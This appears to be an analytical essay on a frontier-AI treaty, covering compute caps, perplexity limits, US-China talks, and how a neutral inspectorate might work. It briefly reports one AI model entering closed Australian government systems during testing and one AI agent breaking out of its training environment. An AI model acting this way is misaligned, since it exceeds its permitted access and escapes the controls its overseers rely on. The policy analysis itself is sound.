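# An international treaty on frontier AI: neutral oversight, enforcement and the value of an alignment protocol that only halves the risk

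## Why a treaty on frontier AI is being proposed

A treaty on frontier AI would be an agreement between states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, or to put that development under an international body. As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI exists, though researchers have written drafts and the United States and China have recently begun limited talks. Supporters of a treaty believe that the technology could be dangerous on a global scale, and that no company or country can deal with the danger by holding back alone.

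### Frontier AI and existential risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Developers train such a system by using software to repeatedly adjust a very large number of internal numerical settings until the system performs well on its training data and tasks. Training a frontier system occupies a great many specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished system, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

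Nobody writes the behaviour of a frontier AI system line by line, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do in a situation that never came up in testing. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and overseers intend. Existing methods achieve much of this with existing systems. Most of the worry is that nobody knows whether they would work for much more capable ones.

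Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so the term usually has a much broader meaning in American government documents. If developers build a superintelligence before alignment methods are reliable enough for it, the system may pursue something other than what its overseers intended, and it would be better than they are at everything they might use to correct it, such as planning and computer security. Existential risk is the chance that this or some other course of events leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Critics dispute every step of the argument, and estimates of the risk range from close to zero to well above one half.

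### Why nobody slows down alone

A company that accepts all of this and decides to slow down loses customers and investors, and probably some of its staff. Its rivals carry on, so one of them builds the dangerous system at nearly the same date anyway. The company bears all the losses from its restraint, while everyone shares any benefit. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what makes sense for itself and the result is one that none of them would have chosen.

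States face the same problem and also have military fears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated in its November 2025 draft agreement that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months.

A number like that could arise if the country in second place is half a year behind and keeps going. It then reaches the point where the leader stopped half a year later, and from then on the pause achieves nothing. The pause gains somewhat more time if the follower has been learning from the leader, because the follower would slow down a little once there was nothing new to copy. American officials think that Chinese developers have been learning this way, and the US has accused China of malicious efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy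 depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from before the September summit.

The six-month estimate is a year old, which is a long time in this field, and there is newer evidence for both a shorter and a longer gap. Chinese models have made major advances and won users among American companies, according to the same report, which suggests a shorter gap. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), which suggests a longer one. Bessent was defending American export limits at the time, and a lag of years in chips need not mean a lag of years in models, because Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in overseas data centres. The US Commerce Department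 moved to restrict that too in the same week. Six months is best treated as a rough estimate.

How hard the problem is to solve depends on what each side would most like to happen. Picture two states, each of which can either race or hold back, and rank the four possible outcomes from one state's point of view, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome | If winning the race is a prize | If the winner would probably lose control of its own system |
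|---|---|---|
| It races, the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the other races | 4 | 4 |

When winning the race is a prize, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It prefers racing alone to joint restraint, and it prefers both racing to being the only one that stops. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and get their third choice, although joint restraint would have given each its second. A mutual promise is worth little here unless each side can check on the other and cheating carries a penalty. When even the winner would probably lose control, the best reply to restraint is restraint, and a state races only for fear of being the only one that stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good evidence that the other side has stopped may be enough to end the race.

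Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about existential risk. President Donald Trump talks about AI as a race worth winning. He has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. In an essay in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development on safety grounds and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted Washington to slow China down, partly by continuing to withhold the best chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei may have good reasons for wanting both, since a lead gives a country room to be careful, but to Beijing an offer of joint restraint that comes with a plan to keep China behind must look a lot like a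 request to accept second place.

### What a treaty could do that laws and promises cannot

A national law can bind every developer in a country and punish those who break it, but it has very little force abroad. American and Chinese regulators cannot inspect data centres in each other's countries, so a law strict enough to slow one country's developers exposes that country to the loss that Trump warns about.

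Export controls affect other countries, but only by denying them technology. They can slow a rival, but they don't show what it is doing with the chips it already has, and they give it a reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own.

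A company's promise is weaker than either, because the company can drop it under competitive pressure, outsiders have no right to check whether the company keeps it, and it doesn't bind competitors.

Under a treaty, each state could agree to limit its own developers for as long as the others limit theirs. The parties could also agree on one definition of what is forbidden, let inspectors into places that a foreign regulator could never enter, and decide beforehand what happens to a state that cheats. In the table's terms, inspection supplies the evidence that states need in an assurance game, and agreed penalties make racing less attractive in a prisoner's dilemma. States can still break treaties or withdraw from them, and a treaty without one of the leading AI states has much the same gap as a national law, because it does not bind that state's developers. But a treaty could at least reduce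 the uncertainty about what other states are doing, which laws and promises leave in place.

### Where the US-China talks stand

Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led talks in New York on 20 September 2026 that focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry afterwards called this the first dialogue on AI held within the two countries' regular trade consultations.

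President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington a few days later, after which both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. China's account, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), put the "next round" of the dialogue in November. The White House gave the same timing and called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). None of these measures restricts the AI systems anyone may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

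The incident channel is the most concrete of these results, but it is still mostly an outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

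A recent case shows why the missing definition matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. Under a definition built around national security threats to the two parties, the United States would probably not have to tell China about an event like this, because the model was American and the computers were Australian. Yet anyone worried about loss of control would want other governments to hear about an AI system that entered closed government systems during its own testing.

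*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin column on what the two countries should discuss next, welcomes the channel as a first step but observes that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had moved some way towards this in a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list that topic, and exchanging practices would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

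It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it. Trump and Xi met two days later in Shenzhen, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Abiri's column of 24 November still described the round as planned for that month. Both governments may treat the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said in advance that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

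Bessent reported one result, that Trump and Xi had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. That rule covers the use of AI in war and would not change any training run in either country. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the meeting. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

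The American government says it does not want a treaty of this kind, which is a bigger obstacle than any of these gaps. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi has sounded much friendlier to the idea. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). This is some evidence of Chinese interest, but perhaps not much, because common limits restrict a country that is behind less than one that is ahead, and Xi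 has not said what inspections China would accept.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. By that standard, the autumn went fairly well. A treaty on frontier AI is a far higher standard, and the United States would have to reverse its stated policy to meet it. Governments do reverse themselves, especially after accidents, but anyone designing such a treaty now has to allow for it arriving late, without some states, and with safety rules that remove only part of the risk. Half is a convenient figure for that part, but it is purely an assumption, since nobody has measured how much existential risk any set of rules would remove. The questions are whether a treaty on frontier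 AI can work, and whether it is worth having if it works only in part.

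## What the treaty would restrict

Superintelligence is hard to forbid directly, because a treaty can only forbid something that an outsider can recognise, in this case preferably before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft that contains the six-month estimate, defines superintelligence for legal purposes as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By the time an inspector could confirm that a system met this definition, it would probably be too late. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

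The treaty would therefore depend almost entirely on its limits. Most proposals define them by the amount of computation used in training, and differ mainly in what happens to a developer who wants to exceed them.

### Why computation stands in for danger

Training a model takes a huge number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and their total measures the size of the training run. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable settings) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros).

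Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. According to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), whose *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals made since 2023, this is the main reason for basing restrictions on training computation. There are also practical reasons. AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them, so other states have some chance of noticing one. A developer also knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists.

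The link between computation and danger is loose, though. The "scaling laws" behind it are observed patterns that may not continue. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale particularly dangerous abilities appear. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit becomes less strict over time.

Other measures also have problems. Scholefield and colleagues report that architectures and training algorithms are hard to quantify and that there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. The number of parameters is easy to state, but it mostly tracks computation and is harder to monitor. The campaign group PauseAI wanted to include any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, but conceded that this rule might be hard to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict. The rule would also now cover a great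 many ordinary models, since they are better than GPT-4.

### The fixed cap of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft that relies almost entirely on limits on computation. States agree to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers may proceed if they can show that they are following safety rules, for example on outside audits, information security and the prediction of dangerous capabilities. The draft leaves smaller systems to national law. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they use.

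The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and Miotti expected them to lower it as algorithms improved. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would also research how to control such systems, so it would be judging evidence it had partly produced.

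Two provisions in the draft would cause problems today. The ban on possession would cover models that already exist, including DeepSeek-R1, a publicly downloadable reasoning model trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Everyone with a copy would be in breach, and no government could get all the copies back. The draft also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, so few of the operations in a very large training run might count under a literal reading. Both problems can be fixed, but they show how much the treaty's effect depends on definitions that negotiators might be tempted to leave to an annex.

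### The halt in the MIRI draft

Two years later, Scher and colleagues chose the same figure of 10^24 FLOP but added many more provisions. Their draft agreement prohibits new training runs above that level. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. To prevent disputes over number formats, the draft counts operations both as 16-bit equivalents and in the format the developer used, and takes the higher total.

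People may keep using existing models, but developers may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Without this lower limit, a company could keep improving a frontier model from before the agreement, which already took far more computation to train than the cap allows. "Training" covers anything that adjusts a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success.

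The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips together outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit fits the training limits reasonably well. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed, which real training runs never reach, so they would need at least two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could pass 10^22 FLOP in little more than a week. Someone could therefore use a small private cluster to hide a run that should have been monitored, but probably not one that the treaty forbids outright.

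The limits look strict beside existing models and laws:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Safety regulation begins in Miotti's draft |
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring begin in the MIRI draft |
| 10^23 | The MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models |
| 10^24 | Both drafts prohibit new training above this point |
| About 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| About 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
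| About 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model |
| 10^25 | The EU AI Act's line for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | Reporting line in a Biden administration order, since revoked |

The ban starts below the level of models the public has used for more than a year without a catastrophe, and a government that thinks the risk is small will see little reason to accept it. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows where the danger starts and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable by the time a treaty takes effect than it would be today, perhaps much more so. This seems a fair defence of a cautious threshold, but it doesn't justify this particular number. The draft leaves the thresholds open to negotiation.

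A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. Its head could make urgent changes immediately, but they would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved. The conditions for ending the halt are much vaguer, and none has a measurable test. They may include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts on methods that work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add others, such as an answer to mass unemployment. The authors think all this could take decades. The two governments would have to agree to end the halt, so either could prolong it.

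The design also assumes that the halt comes before any system exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. After that point, limits on training would not be enough, and Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would need more invasive controls on inference. In late 2025 they judged their draft technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. Each year of delay adds more capable models to those the treaty would leave in use.

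### Why the draft restricts research

The most contentious part of the MIRI draft is Article VIII, which restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Applications built for one purpose, such as self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted. The authors see the restriction as unavoidable because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computation, so a treaty that limited only computation would let algorithmic progress continue.

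They describe three ways in which this could happen. The first is gradual. Historically, the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The second is a sudden advance. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress, and another such idea could arrive with little warning. Third, somebody might find a quite different way of building AI that needs few specialised chips, and chip limits would then restrict the wrong thing.

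The treaty would have states tell scientists what they may not investigate, which Scher and colleagues accept is "normally a bad idea". They argue that preventing superintelligence requires stopping the research that leads to it, however unwelcome that is, and that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They hope the restriction would have negligible effects outside AI, but concede that it may have to be fairly broad within it. Another objection is that keeping track of researchers would give governments a tool of repression. Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

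The reply is persuasive if the aim is a halt lasting decades, because a cap on computation would not stay effective that long if research were unrestricted. It is less convincing on how narrow the restriction would be. The draft's list of methods used to create frontier models includes optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), data curation and training algorithms. Much ordinary machine learning depends on the same methods. A better optimiser for a weather model may well be better for a language model too. Officials would have to decide thousands of cases like this, and those who fear extinction will tend to refuse permission.

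Enforcement also relies on the small number of people who can develop new models, estimated at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors can interview them, and some will become whistleblowers. This helps less as AI systems take over more of the development work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) names that shift as one of two things to watch closely in 2027.

Other supporters of a long delay want the opposite policy on research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which humanity postpones superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up to the frontier. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduce it as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and write that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Open research makes it harder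 for one company or state to pull ahead in secret, but it also gives every new method to anyone with a hidden data centre, which the MIRI draft tries to prevent. Which policy is safer depends largely on how well states can find hidden chips.

### A treaty that pauses development only on evidence

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

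A pause would depend on a judgement about a particular development effort, so size alone would never make a model illegal. Presumably the pause would end when that judgement changed, even if the field of alignment as a whole had not matured. Much of this could start soon, because the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada already had safety institutes or something similar by early 2025. The treaty would also give up far less of the benefit of new AI systems than a halt would, so governments that reject the MIRI draft might still consider it.

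The drawback is that a conditional treaty depends entirely on its audits, and the UK's institute has written that present tests cannot certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. The researcher Luca Righetti expects that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would persuade policymakers and the public. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If an audit of a new model were unclear, training would continue under Righetti's assumption but stop under Miotti and Wasil's rule. As long as nobody can give strong evidence that a very capable model is safe, a conditional treaty that puts the burden on developers might be nearly as restrictive as a halt.

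Some proposals combine these approaches. Tolga Bilge's 2023 treaty blueprint reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbids anyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Other researchers use levels of risk instead of compute thresholds. A joint laboratory would take over above the "tolerable" level, and all work would stop at the "unacceptable" level until better safety methods exist.

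The treaty's design affects what it would mean for safety rules to halve existential risk. A halt provides safety by stopping developers from building frontier systems, so its main dangers are cheating, the treaty's collapse and a late start. A conditional treaty lets development continue, and some risk remains in every model that passes an audit by mistake. This kind of treaty needs an alignment protocol, the tests, training rules and approval steps that developers would have to follow, from its first day. The MIRI draft would need one only at the end, for the monitored project that might follow the halt.

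### The dispute over what to measure

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue about how AI should be measured. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures on a measure called perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using it to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

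Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.1, and its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity until they had met a safety condition.

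Altman and Brockman want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and they think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they want the same rules for all but do not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, and that the company says it lost ground to competitors as a result. The proposal is for an agreement between companies, but a treaty would have to supply roughly the parts that it lacks.

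Perplexity is attractive because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs. If a company finds an algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the computation, the perplexity score reflects the improvement but a compute threshold does not. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this point in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

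However, perplexity describes a model as it is after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which can make the model far more useful at science or programming. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. So a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted nearly everything else OpenAI achieved up to late 2025. Pretraining started to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. These comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI measured the models on a small sample of text and changed how it divides text into tokens during this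 period.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit would give companies a reason to rely more on it. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica, describing the reply, notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

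Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment for the AI Futures Project, that companies could also game the measure. For example, a company could build a model that never produces the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would then have a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite, and the model would satisfy any limit while remaining just as useful. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might have to read a company's code and training data to catch subtler ones. Pachocki had already raised the difficulty of comparing the measure across companies, which divide text differently and train on different data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set.

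They worry more that companies would go on discovering better training methods while a limit is in force, without using them. These methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump when somebody lifted or broke the limit. They would therefore like to restrict progress in pretraining algorithms as well, which brings them close to Article VIII of the MIRI draft. They still favour a perplexity limit, even on its own, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because a flawed standard can be amended and would buy some time. Kaplan's objections also seem to count more against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all. The MIRI draft's count of training operations includes reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure, so a treaty could limit both perplexity and training operations.

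A treaty could also limit the effort that goes into improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the total computation that companies use to improve capabilities and let them use the rest for safety work or serving customers. This could slow the many experiments behind new algorithms, which a cap on single training runs would mostly permit. But someone has to decide which activities count as capabilities work, and companies have a strong incentive to relabel theirs. Westover and Sheffield accept that no definition can be exact, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through. All of these measures depend a good deal on who does the classifying and auditing, and on whether rival states would trust them.

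## The international body and what would make it neutral

Rival governments will accept foreign inspectors only if they think the inspectors' organisation is neutral, and people use "neutral" to mean at least four different things. Suppose an inspector visits a Chinese data centre to check the size of a training run. Officials in Beijing may suspect that the inspector is loyal to the United States. Or they may trust the inspector but believe that the inspector's superiors take orders from Washington. A safety campaigner may worry more that the inspector used to work for an AI company and hopes to do so again. The data centre's owners don't want the inspector to learn how they train their models.

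Neutrality can mean impartial staff, control balanced between rival states, independence from the companies, or inspection methods that reveal only whether a company obeyed the rules. The inspection methods are mainly a technical problem, while the other three depend on how states set up the body. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, honest scientists may work under a board on which one side always wins the vote, or two rivals may share control equally but each fill half the offices with its own loyal officials.

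### An inspectorate or a network of institutes

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Scher and colleagues borrow a good deal from it for the MIRI draft, including its strict confidentiality. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but the agency still publishes detailed reports. It has also relied on intelligence from member states, for example about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, so some of its evidence comes from governments with a stake in the result.

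The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it puts no such duty on the United States or China. Inspectors under a treaty on frontier AI would probably spend most of their time in those two countries. The IAEA's record is therefore little evidence of whether an agency can stay neutral between two superpowers while it inspects both.

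Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would rely on a network of existing national AI safety institutes instead of a new agency. Each institute belongs to a government, though, and none of the seven they list is Chinese. If the American and British institutes ordered a Chinese company to pause, the Chinese government would hardly see the order as neutral. The network would need a Chinese member with equal standing, and a rule for what happens when the institutes disagree.

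*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the work among a council that takes political decisions, a commission that gives scientific advice, an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, a joint laboratory, and a separate mechanism for settling disputes. The separation is useful because the people who judge an accusation need not be the ones who investigated it, or politicians from the accused state.

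### A single project with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a much more powerful body. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most cognitive work.) The consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI above a certain size, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs everywhere else. The three argue that an audit after training may come too late, because a system could become dangerous during training. In their view, someone has to monitor the whole run and be able to stop it, and this requires a single facility.

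The consortium would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to redesign them so that researchers could understand them and prove them safe. It would build anything more capable only after it had done this. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new ideas.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility in a neutral place and suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China. Researchers would come from many countries but work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving. The consortium would be almost completely independent of companies, since no private company could still build frontier AI. But it would have an interest of its own, because the people who had spent years on a system would belong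 to the same organisation that decided whether it was safe.

Membership is also a problem for the plan. Every state could join and share in the benefits, which might at first be medical or scientific discoveries. But a laboratory that admits researchers from every state is hard to keep secure, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggest wide participation in the ban but limited participation in the most advanced research. Most members would then have to rely on what the insiders told them about that research. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) says such a consortium would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but Hausenloy and colleagues set out no voting rules, so it is unclear who would exercise that oversight.

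The paper also acknowledges that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several with different ideas. It mentions a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be somewhat less secure. It does not try to show that governments would agree to any of this.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have seriously discussed international ownership of a dangerous technology before. In March 1946 a group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not keep atomic energy under control. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the group wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's supply of uranium and similar materials and to run every plant with a possible military use. The authority would spread its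 plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June. It left mining and refining to private industry and threatened violators with swift punishment. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to protect itself from penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and that the veto remain. At the end of the year ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept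 the plan from going further.

The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side wanted an agreement badly enough. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Many American officials thought that their monopoly on the bomb gave them diplomatic power and would last for years, but it ended in August 1949.

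The order of the steps made things worse, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where American bombers could find the Soviet programme.

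The Soviet government did not believe that the authority would be neutral. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". This fear was reasonable, because most members of the UN General Assembly leaned towards the United States, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes. Moscow therefore wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council. More scrupulous staff would not have met the Soviet objection, which was to who controlled them.

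Zaidi and Dafoe think that the failure had more than enough causes and that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. They also warn against drawing too much from a single case. An AI treaty is harder than a nuclear one because private companies develop AI, it already matters a great deal to the economy, and it is harder to monitor from outside. More warheads also add little once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas there is no known level of AI beyond which more would be useless. But Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong, and the United States and China are much closer to equality in AI than those two powers were in atomic weapons.

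According to Soviet archives, Stalin approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, after the Americans had attacked the Soviet position for omitting any mention of control. The Soviet bomb programme continued anyway. A government can endorse international control in general terms without giving up much, so the test of its commitment is whether it will accept particular inspectors at particular sites.

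Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the IAEA as a much weaker successor to the 1946 proposals and suggests that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted measures. That seems right for the near future, because the joint consortium would require the United States and China to give up more than any inspectorate would, and to do so before they had any experience of working together.

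### Article III of the MIRI draft

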